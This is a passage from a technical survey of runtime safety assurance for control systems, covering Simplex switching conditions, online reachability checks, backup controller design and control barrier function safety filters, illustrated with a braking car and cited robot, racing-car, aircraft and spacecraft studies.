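Only the longest prediction, 0.75 s, kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. At 0.5 s, the robot stayed within the limit with either backup alone but not with the two combined. The violations occurred when the module switched directly to the faster backup, so some of the extra room for the primary controller was not safe on the real robot. The 0.75 s was found by trial and error, with five to ten injected faults per configuration and curvature, and no proof links it to the size of the model's error. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers only the idealized robot, and the evidence for the real one comes from testing. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delay in the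 offline calculation, but the method scales badly with the number of variables, and this would add more.

In a final test, the primary controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. With a prediction horizon of 0.6 s, the robot completed three runs on an urban track and stayed within 0.42 m of the path. The backup controllers took over about once per run, for at most about a second, not counting activations at the start and end of the track.

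The check times reported earlier come from 81,749 control periods on the real robot, and the slowest check took almost 150 times as long as the average. Jäger and colleagues have not explained that gap, and the slowest time they observed is not a proven upper limit.

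## Switching conditions computed while the system runs

Unforeseen obstacles, such as a parked van or a crate left on a factory floor, change which states are recoverable, so engineers can't compute the recoverable region for them in advance. The decision module can instead test each command as it arrives by simulating the command and then the backup's recovery, with obstacles placed where the sensors currently detect them. Each simulation only has to follow one path from the present state, so the module doesn't compute the whole recoverable region.

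### Simulating the recovery

If the primary controller proposes the command u in state x, the model predicts the next state x⁺ = F(x, u). As before, φ(t; x⁺) is the state t seconds after the backup takes over there, and C is the constraint set. Let H be the length of the simulated recovery. The recovery has to end in a backup set B, a small region where the plant can stay safely for ever, such as standstill for a car or a loiter circle for an aircraft. The module admits u only if the plant stays in C during the coming period and

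φ(t; x⁺) ∈ C for 0 ≤ t ≤ H, and φ(H; x⁺) ∈ B.

The condition on B extends the guarantee from a few simulated seconds to all future time. B lies inside C, and engineers have proved beforehand that the plant never leaves B while the backup is in control. The simulation therefore covers the first H seconds, and the proof covers all the time after that. Together they show that x⁺ is recoverable, so the induction argument for precomputed regions also works here. This test is called an implicit check because it establishes that one state belongs to the recoverable region without describing the region.

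H has to be long enough for the backup to finish. The car's backup needs 3.6 seconds to stop from 18 m/s. If the module simulated only 3 seconds, the car would still be moving at 3 m/s at the end, and the module would reject every proposal, however far away the wall was. A short simulation is safe, but a 3-second one would prevent the primary controller from driving faster than 15 m/s.

If H = 4 seconds and the car is 37 m from the wall, moving at 18 m/s, the network might propose to accelerate at 3 m/s². After one period of 0.1 s, the car would be 35.2 m from the wall, moving at 18.3 m/s, and would need 33.5 m to stop. The simulated car stops 1.7 m short of the wall, so the module allows the command.

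At the next step the network proposes the same acceleration again. This would leave the car 33.3 m from the wall at 18.6 m/s, and it needs 34.6 m to stop from that speed. The simulated car hits the wall, so the module rejects the command. If the network had proposed braking gently at 2 m/s², the car would have had 33.4 m left and needed 32.8 m, so the module would have accepted the command. The worst-case rule, which depends only on the state, requires 36.4 m at this point and would hand control to the backup for either command.

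### From a single path to a set of paths

One simulated path proves something only if the measured state is exact and the model is right. If the car's speed sensor is accurate to 0.5 m/s, the stopping distance at a reading of 18 m/s could be anywhere from 30.6 to 34.2 m. With such uncertainty, the module has to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in at each moment, and check all of it.

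Engineers long considered this calculation too slow to run inside a control loop. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) made it fast enough in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* by combining it with a region computed offline. They first use the older method of linear matrix inequalities to compute an ellipsoid in which the backup provably stabilizes the plant. At run time, the module calculates the reachable set under the primary controller and then under the backup. It accepts the primary controller's command if every state respects the constraints until the whole set is inside the ellipsoid, which serves as the backup set. The ellipsoid shortens the forecast, so the error from the wrapping effect has less time to grow.

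Their test case was an inverted pendulum whose motor has limited force. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), the journal version, reports a verified region more than twice as large as with the earlier approach. The conference paper calls it 227% larger, which would literally mean more than three times the size, so the later wording is safer to quote. The gain is plausible because the online check can admit, one at a time, some of the recoverable states that an ellipse misses. The team also ran the calculation on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are small, cheap chips, and describes this as the first such demonstration on embedded hardware.

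The algorithm is an "anytime" method, so it produces a usable answer early and improves it while time remains. It covers the forecast with a chain of boxes that together contain every possible trajectory. If a box touches an obstacle, the danger may be real or the boxes may just be too large, so the algorithm halves the time step and starts again with smaller boxes. If it has to stop early, its answer is still correct but more cautious.

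This leaves open how long the first usable answer can take. Lübke and Schupp (2021) point out in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* that systems with hard deadlines need a proven upper limit on computing time. They make such a limit possible by fixing the precision in advance according to the time available. The smallest limit they obtained on an Infineon microprocessor was about 33 ms, which would fit into the car's control period of 100 ms but is about ten times the 3.2 ms that Damare and colleagues' microgrid allowed.

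### Learned controllers on a model racing car

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues applied the algorithm to the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Four learned controllers steered the car in turn. Two imitated a conventional controller, one using camera images and the other using LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. The other two had learned by trial and error. All four were trained on a track without obstacles, at an assumed speed of 1 m/s.

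The decision module forecast the car's motion one second ahead, 20 times a second. If the reachable set touched a wall or a traffic cone, the module handed control to the backup, which steered toward gaps between obstacles. The learned controller regained control after 25 consecutive safe forecasts, or 1.25 seconds.

This test is weaker than the implicit check because it holds the proposed command constant for the second and doesn't simulate the backup. For the full-size car at 18 m/s, a one-second forecast at constant speed would allow any distance over 18 m, although the car needs 32.4 m to stop. A forecast of 3.6 seconds, the full stopping time, would be safe but would switch to the backup at 64.8 m, twice the distance needed. Musau and colleagues chose one second after measuring how long the small car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. They had not verified the backup, and they acknowledge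 that the car could enter a state from which every path ends in a crash.

Musau and colleagues ran 1,440 simulations of up to a minute each, at speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, with and without six randomly placed cones. The car crashed in 93 of them, or 6.5%. Of these crashes, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitating controllers, and a longer forecast prevented them in later runs. The paper calls the result a 93.5% success rate in preventing unsafe behavior, but it reports no runs without the monitor, so it is unclear how many crashes the monitor prevented.

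The real car completed 80 runs at 0.5 and 1 m/s, without cones, and never crashed. However, the learned controllers drove only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the configuration, and the backup drove the rest. Most of the laboratory track was less than a meter wide, and a car that holds its steering angle for a full second on such a track usually heads for a wall. The test is therefore too strict in bends, because it assumes a constant command. It is also too lenient about recovery, since it doesn't simulate the backup.

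A more realistic forecast would predict how the learned controller will steer during that second. For the camera-based controller, the module would have to generate the images the camera will record, and Musau and colleagues did not see how to do this. The implicit check avoids the problem because it needs only the primary controller's next command and assumes the backup takes over after that.

Some checks in the experiments also ran late. The car's computer ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a task will finish. With a budget of 25 ms per check, no configuration averaged more than 0.07% late checks, or about one a minute. With 10 ms, the worst configuration averaged 1.74%, or about 21 a minute. A designer therefore has to decide what the actuators do when a check doesn't finish in time.

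*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) is an extended version that adds other cars to the track. The module also forecasts a reachable set for each opponent and switches if any of these sets overlaps the car's own. It assumes that opponents keep their speed and direction during the forecast, so a "safe" result can be wrong if an opponent swerves.

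### Black-Box Simplex: storing the plan that passed

An implicit check also relies on the backup later doing what the module simulated. A simple braking rule will. A backup that solves an optimization problem in every period may find a good plan during the check and a bad one, or none, when the plant needs it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, solve this by keeping the plan itself. Each period runs as follows:

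1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup extends the proposal into a sequence of commands that should bring the plant to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence, with its last command repeated for ever, and accepts it only if no state breaks a rule.
4. An accepted sequence replaces the one in memory. Otherwise the old one stays.
5. The actuators carry out the next command from memory.

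For the car at 37 m, the accepted sequence is to accelerate for one period, brake fully until the car stops, and keep the brakes on. When the module rejects the second acceleration, the next command in memory is full braking, and the car stops 1.7 m from the wall. It would stop there even if the backup software had crashed in the meantime. A late check counts as a rejection, so a missed deadline reduces performance but not safety.

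Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that the first stored sequence is safe and the module accepts only safe ones. The module and its model of the plant therefore need verification, but the controllers do not. Designers must also find a way to test whether a finite sequence leaves the plant permanently safe.

The first case study simulated robots that start at rest on a circle and swap places with the robots opposite. Both controllers used model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimization problem to plan a few steps ahead. Mehmood and colleagues stopped the solver early to make it unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the backup produced a plan at step 11 that would have made two robots cross paths. The module rejected the plan, and the stored commands kept the robots apart. In a run with twelve robots, the module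 fell back on stored commands ten times. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart; the minimum allowed was 1.7.

The module judged the robots permanently safe if, at the end of the sequence, no two were heading along straight lines that cross. This test is not quite sufficient, because a fast robot could overtake a slow one on a parallel line and pass closer than 1.7 units.

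Another gap is that the proof covers only the states at each step, and the steps are 0.3 seconds apart. At the top speed of 2 units per second, two robots can move 1.2 units relative to each other in that time. They could be 1.7 units apart at two successive steps but only 1.59 units apart in between. A slightly larger limit would cover the difference.

The second case study used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighters with 16 state variables per aircraft. The primary controller flew each aircraft straight across a circle, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has considered only two aircraft at a time, but here every aircraft ran a copy against each of the others. The module enforced a minimum horizontal distance of 1,500 feet; in aviation, less than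 500 feet counts as a near collision.

| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but turned the aircraft much farther off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex interfered less and let them pass closer together. The test for permanent safety is also sounder here. It requires that, at the end of the sequence, every aircraft is flying nearly level and the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds. If two aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, the distance between them can never shrink again.

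These results depend on the simulated aircraft following the module's forecast. With 15 aircraft the margin was half a foot, which leaves no room for wind or model error beyond what the 1,500-foot limit already includes. Stored sequences are also more sensitive to such errors than an ordinary backup, because they are fixed lists of commands that don't respond to new measurements. In another test with the seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues assumed that each position and velocity could be wrong by 0.1. After 12 steps, the velocity error adds 0.36 to the uncertainty in a robot's position, for a total of 0.46. Two robots then need up to 0.92 units of extra clearance, more than half the separation limit. The calculation took only about 1.5 ms, but Mehmood and colleagues don't report how many more proposals the module would have to reject.

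Simulation speed is a bigger obstacle for the aircraft. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor simulating 15 in turn would run about 3.7 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between commands, it could simulate about seven seconds of flight, but crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. Faster code or several processors could make the simulation fast enough, but the demonstration did not have to keep up with real aircraft.

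A single module also has to know the state of every aircraft and command them all. If each vehicle runs its own monitor instead, each monitor's forecast depends on what the other vehicles will do. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) raises the question of what happens when every member of a swarm switches to its backup at once. A maneuver that is safe for one drone may not be safe if its neighbors make it too.

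### Regions that grow during operation

Online checks repeat much of their work. A racing car passes the same bend every lap, and the module makes almost the same forecast each time. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that stores the results. It starts with a small recoverable region verified offline. When the primary controller's command would move the plant out of this region, the module calculates where the backup would take the plant from the predicted state. If every path leads back into the region, or into a loop with no unsafe states, the module adds the states on those paths to the region. The next time the plant reaches one of these states, the module needs only a quick lookup.

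The module first enlarges the predicted state into a box so that each proof applies to more than one point. Larger boxes reduce the number of proofs needed, but the proofs fail more often. Over 7.5 simulated laps, the smallest of four box sizes led to 2,945 successful extensions and 123 interventions by the backup. Boxes four times as wide led to 803 extensions and 268 interventions.

If the backup fails from the new state, the module can try to repair the backup. In a simple example, a quantity x has to stay between −3 and 8. When x is 6 and rising, the original backup does nothing and lets x exceed 8. The repair procedure tries short sequences of commands and finds that "down, down" brings x back to 4, which is inside the verified region. It checks the sequence by reachability analysis and adds it to the backup as a rule for that situation. Two such repairs extend the verified region from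 [−1, 4] to [−1, 8].

The method can also enforce deadlines, which a fixed safe region doesn't express. Maderbacher and colleagues simulated two connected water tanks. Neither level was allowed to exceed 0.8 m, and if the level in the right-hand tank fell below 0.12 m, it had to reach 0.3 m within 30 time units. They ran three primary controllers for 500 control cycles each. One never added water, one added it constantly and one behaved erratically. The module needed fewer new proofs as the runs went on, but the backup still had to intervene regularly with the first two controllers because their commands would have broken the rules.

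The larger test simulated a car on the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The car had to leave the curbs at the edge of the track within two time units. The primary controller followed either the middle of the road or an optimized racing line. The first lap required many proofs, and the number then settled at around 40 per lap because the car never repeated its path exactly.

Calculating the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. An ordinary switching test took about 10 ms, and a proof that extended the region took up to a second, which is too long for many control loops. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that the backup can take over while the proof runs in the background, so that the result is ready for the next attempt. Repair is much slower, taking 4 hours for ten laps at Spielberg and 18 hours for ten laps at Silverstone, so they recommend doing it in a simulator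 before deployment.

The proof that the region remains safe as it grows assumes that the reachability software makes no mistakes. If the module extends its own region during operation, engineers must also verify that software, which is far more complex than a lookup in a fixed region. The simulated car was also an easy test, because it could change speed instantly and so had no stopping distance, which is the main thing a switching condition for a real car must account for.

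## Designing the backup controller

A weak backup makes the recoverable region small, so the decision module has to intervene early. A faulty one invalidates the whole safety argument.

### What a backup must satisfy

A backup has to work from every state in which the module may call it. Many of these states are difficult, because the module usually switches near the edge of the recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that this region has to account for the plant's inertia, so the backup has enough time to act. Actuator delay matters for the same reason. If the car's brakes do nothing for the first 0.2 s, it travels 3.6 m at 18 m/s before it starts to slow down.

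The backup's commands must also stay within the actuators' limits. Clamping any controller's output ensures this. For example, if a car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², a command to brake at 8 m/s² is reduced to 5 m/s². The proof must then cover the clamped controller, because stopping from 18 m/s would take 20.3 m at 8 m/s² but takes 32.4 m at 5 m/s².

Each backup command must leave another safe command available, a property that Hobbs and colleagues call viability. For example, a swerve that avoids a van fails this requirement if the car then can't avoid a wall.

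A backup should depend on as few sensors and as little software as possible. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the primary controller. If both controllers run on one computer and its operating system freezes, both stop. A shared sensor creates the same problem, which is why *Synergistic Simplex* recommends different algorithms or different types of sensor. Full braking is attractive here because it needs no camera or distance measurement, and only the decision module needs the wall's position.

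Finally, the backup must not cause other kinds of harm, a requirement Hobbs and colleagues call innocuity. An elevator must not move while its doors are open, and a robot attached to another robot may damage both if it moves suddenly. Designers handle such cases with interlocks, which block the backup under certain conditions. But an interlock creates states in which the plant has no backup, so the safety proof doesn't cover them unless engineers protect the plant in some other way.

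### Where a recovery can end

For ground vehicles and multirotor drones, the backup set in which a recovery ends is usually standstill. A stationary car on level ground stays where it is without any control. A hovering drone needs working motors, sensors and software, and its battery may last only minutes, so its recovery should end with a landing. A car that stops in a motorway lane is not safe, so minimal-risk maneuvers for automated vehicles must also account for where the vehicle stops.

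A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller can fly it in a circle instead. An aircraft with speed v and bank angle θ turns with a radius of v²/(g tan θ), where g is 9.81 m/s². A drone flying at 25 m/s with a 30° bank has a turn radius of 110 m and completes a lap in about 28 s. If it holds that bank in a wind of 8 m/s, the circle drifts about 220 m downwind per lap. The backup has to correct for this drift, or the loiter area has to be large enough to allow for it. Loitering gives the operator time to arrange a landing, but it is safe only while fuel lasts.

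A spacecraft near another one can use an orbit that needs no thrust. Hobbs and colleagues consider a chaser that must stay at least a distance R from a target in circular orbit. Let x₁ be the chaser's height above the target, x₂ its distance along the orbit, and n the target's angular speed. If the chaser's relative speeds satisfy

ẋ₁ = (n/2)x₂ and ẋ₂ = −2nx₁,

it coasts around the target on the ellipse x₁² + x₂²/4 = b². This passive ellipse is twice as long as it is high, and its closest points to the target are a distance b above and below it. It is therefore safe if b ≥ R. The chaser can also wait at rest relative to the target, on the same orbit and at least R ahead or behind. Neither option uses fuel, which matters because running out of fuel also breaks a constraint in this example.

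A very small disturbance can push the plant out of such a set. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' simulations, n is 0.001027 rad/s, so one orbit takes about 102 minutes. On an ellipse with b = 500 m, the chaser passes above the target at 1.03 m/s. An error of 1 cm/s in that speed makes the ellipse drift about 180 m along the orbit on every revolution. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup that steers the plant back toward the set after a disturbance, or a larger invariant region around the set.

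Some plants have no obvious safe state. An inverted pendulum falls if its controller stops, and a microgrid that shuts down no longer supplies its customers. The backup for such a plant has to keep doing a simpler version of the job, and the backup set is a region in which it can do so indefinitely. If engineers can't find such a region, they may settle for a guarantee that lasts a limited time. Hobbs and colleagues demonstrate this with two vehicles on a collision course. Their check covers the next 10 s and doesn't require the vehicles to end in a safe state, so it doesn't guarantee safety afterwards. If a collision is already unavoidable, returning to the recoverable region may not be the best response, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a method that minimizes damage instead.

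### One maneuver, several, or a computed controller

The simplest backup is a single fixed maneuver, such as full braking or the roll-and-pull maneuver in fighter aircraft. A small library of maneuvers lets the primary controller act for longer, because the module can wait until only one maneuver remains available before using it. Hobbs and colleagues call this approach popular and report that an automatic system for avoiding midair collisions considers nine maneuvers, while ground-collision systems for small drones and cargo aircraft may consider three or more.

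Suppose the car is approaching a stationary van at 18 m/s and can avoid it by moving 2 m to the right. With a sideways acceleration of up to 5 m/s², this takes 1.26 s and 22.8 m. If the backup can only brake, the module has to act 32.4 m from the van, plus the margin for one control period. If it can also swerve, the module can wait until the van is about 23 m away. The car is still moving at 18 m/s after the swerve and needs another 32.4 m to stop, so the new lane must be clear for about 55 m from the start of the maneuver. But if the module waits until the car is too close to brake, and the sensors have missed a motorcycle in the new lane, the backup would have no safe maneuver left.

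A plant that faces several hazards needs a way to choose between conflicting recoveries. For example, an aircraft might be heading toward the ground and the edge of its permitted airspace at once. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a single integrated system can look for a maneuver that avoids both, but takes much more money and time to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify and upgrade individually, but the switch between them needs more verification. If the switch deals with the most critical hazard first, the aircraft may avoid the ground but leave its airspace.

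The third option is a controller whose commands a computer derives from a model of the plant, either before deployment or during operation. The evidence differs for each kind of backup:

- For a fixed maneuver, engineers can simulate and test it over the range of speeds, loads and starting positions in which the module may call it.
- A library needs the same evidence for every maneuver, plus evidence that the module chooses correctly between them.
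- A linear controller computed in advance can come with a Lyapunov function. A short matrix calculation confirms that the function falls, but engineers still have to show that the linear model matches the real plant.
- An optimizer that plans during operation may fail to find a plan in time. The module can check each plan and keep the last safe one, as in Black-Box Simplex.

Hobbs and colleagues use an optimizer as the backup in their spacecraft example. It searches for a series of thruster commands that puts the spacecraft on a safe natural trajectory, and the module treats a state as safe if the optimizer finds such a series. The spacecraft moves slowly enough for the module to work in one-second steps. Fast vehicles leave far less time for the search, and weight, power, vibration or radiation limits the computers that many of them can use.

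Engineers often prefer a simple backup maneuver, even where an optimal one would intervene later or more gently, because they can verify it in advance and it needs little computation. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people also trust a maneuver more if they understand it and it matches their training. Trust affects safety directly when operators can switch the system off.

### Computing a backup with a deadline

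Many design methods guarantee that the plant will recover eventually, but set no deadline. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design the backup to return the plant by a deadline to a preferred region, where the primary controller works well, without breaking a safety limit on the way.

They first convert the deadline into a rate at which the Lyapunov function V must fall. Let r be the shortest distance from the target state to the edge of the preferred region, R the greatest distance to the edge of the safe region, and k the number of control periods before the deadline. In each period, V must fall by at least the fraction

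α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/k).

With a control period of 20 ms, a deadline of 2.5 s gives k = 125. If R is four times r, V must then fall by 2.2% per period. A deadline of 1 s raises this to 5.4%. A solver then searches for the controller and its ellipse together, making the ellipse as large as it can. Linear matrix inequalities enforce the required fall in V and keep the ellipse inside the safety limits.

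Adhikary and Dey repeat the calculation for control periods between 20 and 300 ms. A backup with a longer period uses less processor time. At 240 ms it runs about four times a second, compared with 50 times at 20 ms. They test the method on simulated models of an aircraft's pitch motion and an inverted pendulum.

| Plant | Recovery deadline | Usable backups found | Longest control period |
|---|---|---|---|
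| Aircraft | 1 s | 5 | 120 ms |
| Aircraft | 2.5 s | 9 | 300 ms |
| Pendulum | 1 s | none, because the regions were too small | – |
| Pendulum | 2 s | 3 | 60 ms |
| Pendulum | 2.5 s | 8 | 240 ms |

During a recovery, the module selects from the backups whose ellipse contains the current state, choosing the one with the largest predicted decrease in its own Lyapunov function. If the backup exceeds its share of processor time while the plant is becoming safer, the module switches to a slower one. If the plant is not becoming safer, the module overrides the limit and signals the scheduler to take time from less critical programs. In one aircraft run, the 240 ms backup acted first, the 300 ms one took over when less processor time was available, and a 60 ms one finished the recovery within the 2.5 s deadline.

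The safety argument still holds across these switches because the state always lies in the active backup's ellipse. The proof of the deadline is less convincing because it sums decreases in different Lyapunov functions, and a step that lowers one can raise another. The inequalities also apply only at the sampling instants. At the permitted pitch rate of 1 rad/s, the aircraft turns 0.3 rad in 300 ms, a large change given the pitch limit of ±0.5 rad. Adhikary and Dey acknowledge that the method works only for linearized models, and they plan real-world tests.

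Other variants adapt the backup to a specific weakness in the model. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes L1-Simplex, whose backup estimates and compensates for bounded model errors, and Net-Simplex, whose recoverable region depends on the delay in the network carrying the commands.

### When the constraints change suddenly

A backup designed in advance may no longer be safe if an obstacle appears inside its recoverable region, and designing a new controller on the spot usually takes too long. *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) keeps the controller and changes its reference state, the state toward which it steers the plant. The ellipse that contains the plant's future motion is centered on the reference state and passes through the present state. Moving the reference state therefore moves and resizes the ellipse immediately, and the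 original Lyapunov function remains valid.

In the earlier example of a cart on a track, the backup steers the cart toward a reference position of 0, and the circle x₁² + x₂² ≤ c bounds the cart's future position and speed. The cart is at 0.6 and moving toward 0 at a speed of 0.3, so the circle has a radius of 0.67. An obstacle now appears at −0.5, inside the circle. Moving the reference to 0.6 in effect commands the backup to stop the cart near its current position. The new circle has a radius of only 0.3, so the cart stays between 0.3 and 0.9.

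In general, Shen and Wang look for the permitted reference that gives the smallest ellipse that avoids all the new constraints. They first stretch the coordinates so that the ellipse becomes a sphere. The permitted point nearest to the present state then gives the smallest sphere, which is safe if its radius is no greater than the distance from its center to each constraint. If the present state is itself a permitted reference, they use it. Otherwise, they find the nearest permitted point with a formula and use a slower numerical search if that point's sphere is unsafe.

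In simulations, the formula was about 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller, and the numerical search was about 100 times faster. With a time limit of 1.5 s, the method succeeded in 49.44% of cases, while redesign never succeeded. The plant still had no proven recovery in about half the cases.

The method assumes that the constraints are linear and that the current state still satisfies them. It also assumes that the plant can rest at any permitted reference. A cart can't stay at position 0.6 while moving, so designers have to exclude references with a nonzero speed. The search doesn't include actuator limits, so designers have to check separately that the plant can carry out the resulting commands.

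### A backup that is rarely used

A backup may control the plant for only a few seconds a year, so a fault in it could stay hidden until an emergency. In many Simplex designs, however, the backup computes a command in every period, even if the decision module doesn't use it. A monitor can detect a crashed backup when its regular "heartbeat" signal stops, and can check that incoming data are within a reasonable range. Hobbs and colleagues also list requirements that the fighter system let pilots trigger the recovery by hand and record every automatic activation.

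Scheduled exercises can provide more evidence, and they take less time than testing the whole system because each recovery is short. Suppose the module calls the backup once every 1,000 hours, and the system is allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If every failed recovery is catastrophic, the backup can fail at most once in a million activations. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million activations without a failure. At 3.6 s per stop, that is 3,000 hours of braking, compared with three billion failure-free hours for testing the whole system directly. But the exercises have to resemble real emergencies, and a planned stop on an empty road is much easier than one at the edge of the recoverable region.

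Fault injection creates these harder cases by deliberately making the primary controller malfunction, so the module has to switch to the backup near the edge of the region. Engineers can run such tests on the real plant, which has all the effects their model leaves out. A proof covers far more starting states than anyone could test, but only for the modeled plant.

The plant also changes with age. If worn brakes reduce the car's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 40.5 m to stop from 18 m/s instead of 32.4 m. The software would still pass all its checks, and gentle everyday braking might not reveal the problem. Engineers could measure the deceleration directly with regular hard stops in a safe place, then update the switching condition or repair the brakes.

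## Switching outright or correcting the command continuously

After the backup takes over, the decision module needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the switching condition permits. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until the plant meets a separate release condition.

### Handing control back

An unlatched switch can chatter, alternating rapidly between the two controllers. This happens in the car travelling at 18 m/s if its network keeps commanding it to hold its current speed. The brakes deliver 5 m/s², but the designers cautiously based the switching condition on 4 m/s². Each period of full braking then adds 0.44 m to the calculated margin, because the car slows down faster than the condition assumes. A period at constant speed uses up 1.8 m. After about four periods of braking, the margin is large enough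 for one period without it, so the module releases the brakes for 0.1 s and then applies them again. The passengers feel about two jolts a second until the car has almost stopped. Hobbs and colleagues add that chatter can wear out actuators and interrupt other components on board.

Hysteresis reduces chatter by using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. If the module returns control only after the margin has grown by 5 m, the first braking phase lasts 1.4 s and slows the car to 11 m/s. A minimum dwell time instead keeps the backup in control for a fixed period, such as one second. This minimum can apply only to the backup, because a module that had to leave the primary controller in control for a second could not intervene in time.

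Dwell times also help with stability. Switching back and forth between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Jäger and colleagues explain that designers can rule this out by proving that an energy-like function falls at each switch or by enforcing a long enough dwell time.

Other release conditions include reaching a particular state or getting a human operator's approval. Jäger and colleagues' robot returns control when its Lyapunov function falls below a chosen fraction of the value at the edge of the target ellipse. They tried fractions of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 in a detailed simulator. With a prediction horizon of 0.5 s, the choice of fraction changed the robot's average distance from the path during recoveries by at most 0.07 m. They attribute this small effect to the symmetry of their recoverable region and expect hysteresis to matter more for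 plants with asymmetric regions.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Hysteresis makes switches less frequent, but each switch still replaces the whole command in a single step. A safety filter can intervene gradually. Hobbs and colleagues call the most common kind an active set invariance filter, which usually relies on a control barrier function.

The method applies to plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the command u enters linearly. As before, h(x) is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. Its rate of change is then also linear in the command:

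ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

The first term is the rate at zero command, and L_g h is the effect of each unit of command.

The plant cannot leave the region if ḣ ≥ 0 whenever h = 0, which is known as Nagumo's condition. A filter that acted only on the edge would be of little use, because the edge has no thickness and the plant could pass it between two checks. The filter therefore applies a related condition everywhere in the region:

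ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h does and reaches zero at the edge. If h always falls as fast as the condition permits, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Every other permitted sequence of commands keeps h on or above this curve, so the region is forward invariant under the filter.

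For the car, h = d − v²/(2b) and u is the acceleration, so ḣ = −v − vu/b. The condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 40 m and 18 m/s, h is 7.6 m. If α is 1 per second, the limit is −2.9 m/s², so the car already has to brake. If α is 5 per second, the limit is +5.6 m/s², so a request to accelerate at 3 m/s² passes unchanged, as it would under Simplex. The table gives the distance from the wall at which each design first intervenes at 18 m/s.

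| Design | Network asks to hold speed | Network asks to accelerate at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, α = 1 per second | 50.4 m | 61.2 m |
| Filter, α = 5 per second | 36.0 m | 38.2 m |
| Simplex | 34.2 m | 35.3 m |

When the network commands a constant speed, the filter with α = 1 starts braking very lightly at 50.4 m. The braking increases to about 2.5 m/s² after 0.75 s and 4 m/s² after 2 s. Simplex goes from no braking to 5 m/s² in one period.

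With α = 10 per second, the reciprocal of the 0.1 s control period, the filter's distances would match those of Simplex. Higher values are dangerous because the proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, whereas a digital controller holds each command for a whole period. With α = 20 and h = 1 m, for example, the filter would permit an acceleration of 0.56 m/s². If the controller holds that command for one period, h falls by 2 m and the car can no longer stop before the wall.

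Since the car has only one command, the filter takes the lower of the request and the limit. With several actuators, it solves a quadratic program for the command u that minimizes ‖u − u_des‖², the squared distance from the requested command u_des, while meeting the barrier condition and the actuator limits. Suppose one unit of the first actuator raises ḣ by 2, one unit of the second raises it by 1, and the request leaves ḣ 5 below the minimum the barrier condition requires. The smallest correction adds 2 units to the first actuator and 1 to the second. If the first can add only 1.5 units, the second has to add 2.

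### When no command satisfies the condition

The proof requires that every state in the region has at least one permitted command that meets the barrier condition. For the car, full braking is always such a command, because it makes ḣ zero when h includes the car's stopping distance.

A simpler choice such as h = d doesn't work on its own because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the command, so the condition places no limit on the command. Higher-order barrier functions solve this by applying the condition twice. The first application gives h₁ = ḣ + α₁h = α₁d − v, which must not become negative, and the second limits how fast h₁ may fall. On the edge of the new region, where v = α₁d, the car has to brake at α₁v or more. With α₁ = 1 per second, a car 18 m from the wall at 18 m/s is on that edge and would have to brake at 18 m/s². Its brakes deliver at most 5 m/s², so the quadratic program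 has no solution.

With α₁ = 0.25 per second, the brakes are sufficient at speeds up to 20 m/s, but the car must then stay 72 m from the wall at 18 m/s, more than twice its stopping distance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a systematic way to choose such constants for linear plants. It uses linear programs to certify that a solution exists throughout a region, and can also identify conflicts that no value of the final constant would resolve. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) also accounts for disturbances. For plants with a single shared command, it derives a number whose sign shows whether a safe command exists and whose size shows how much control authority remains.

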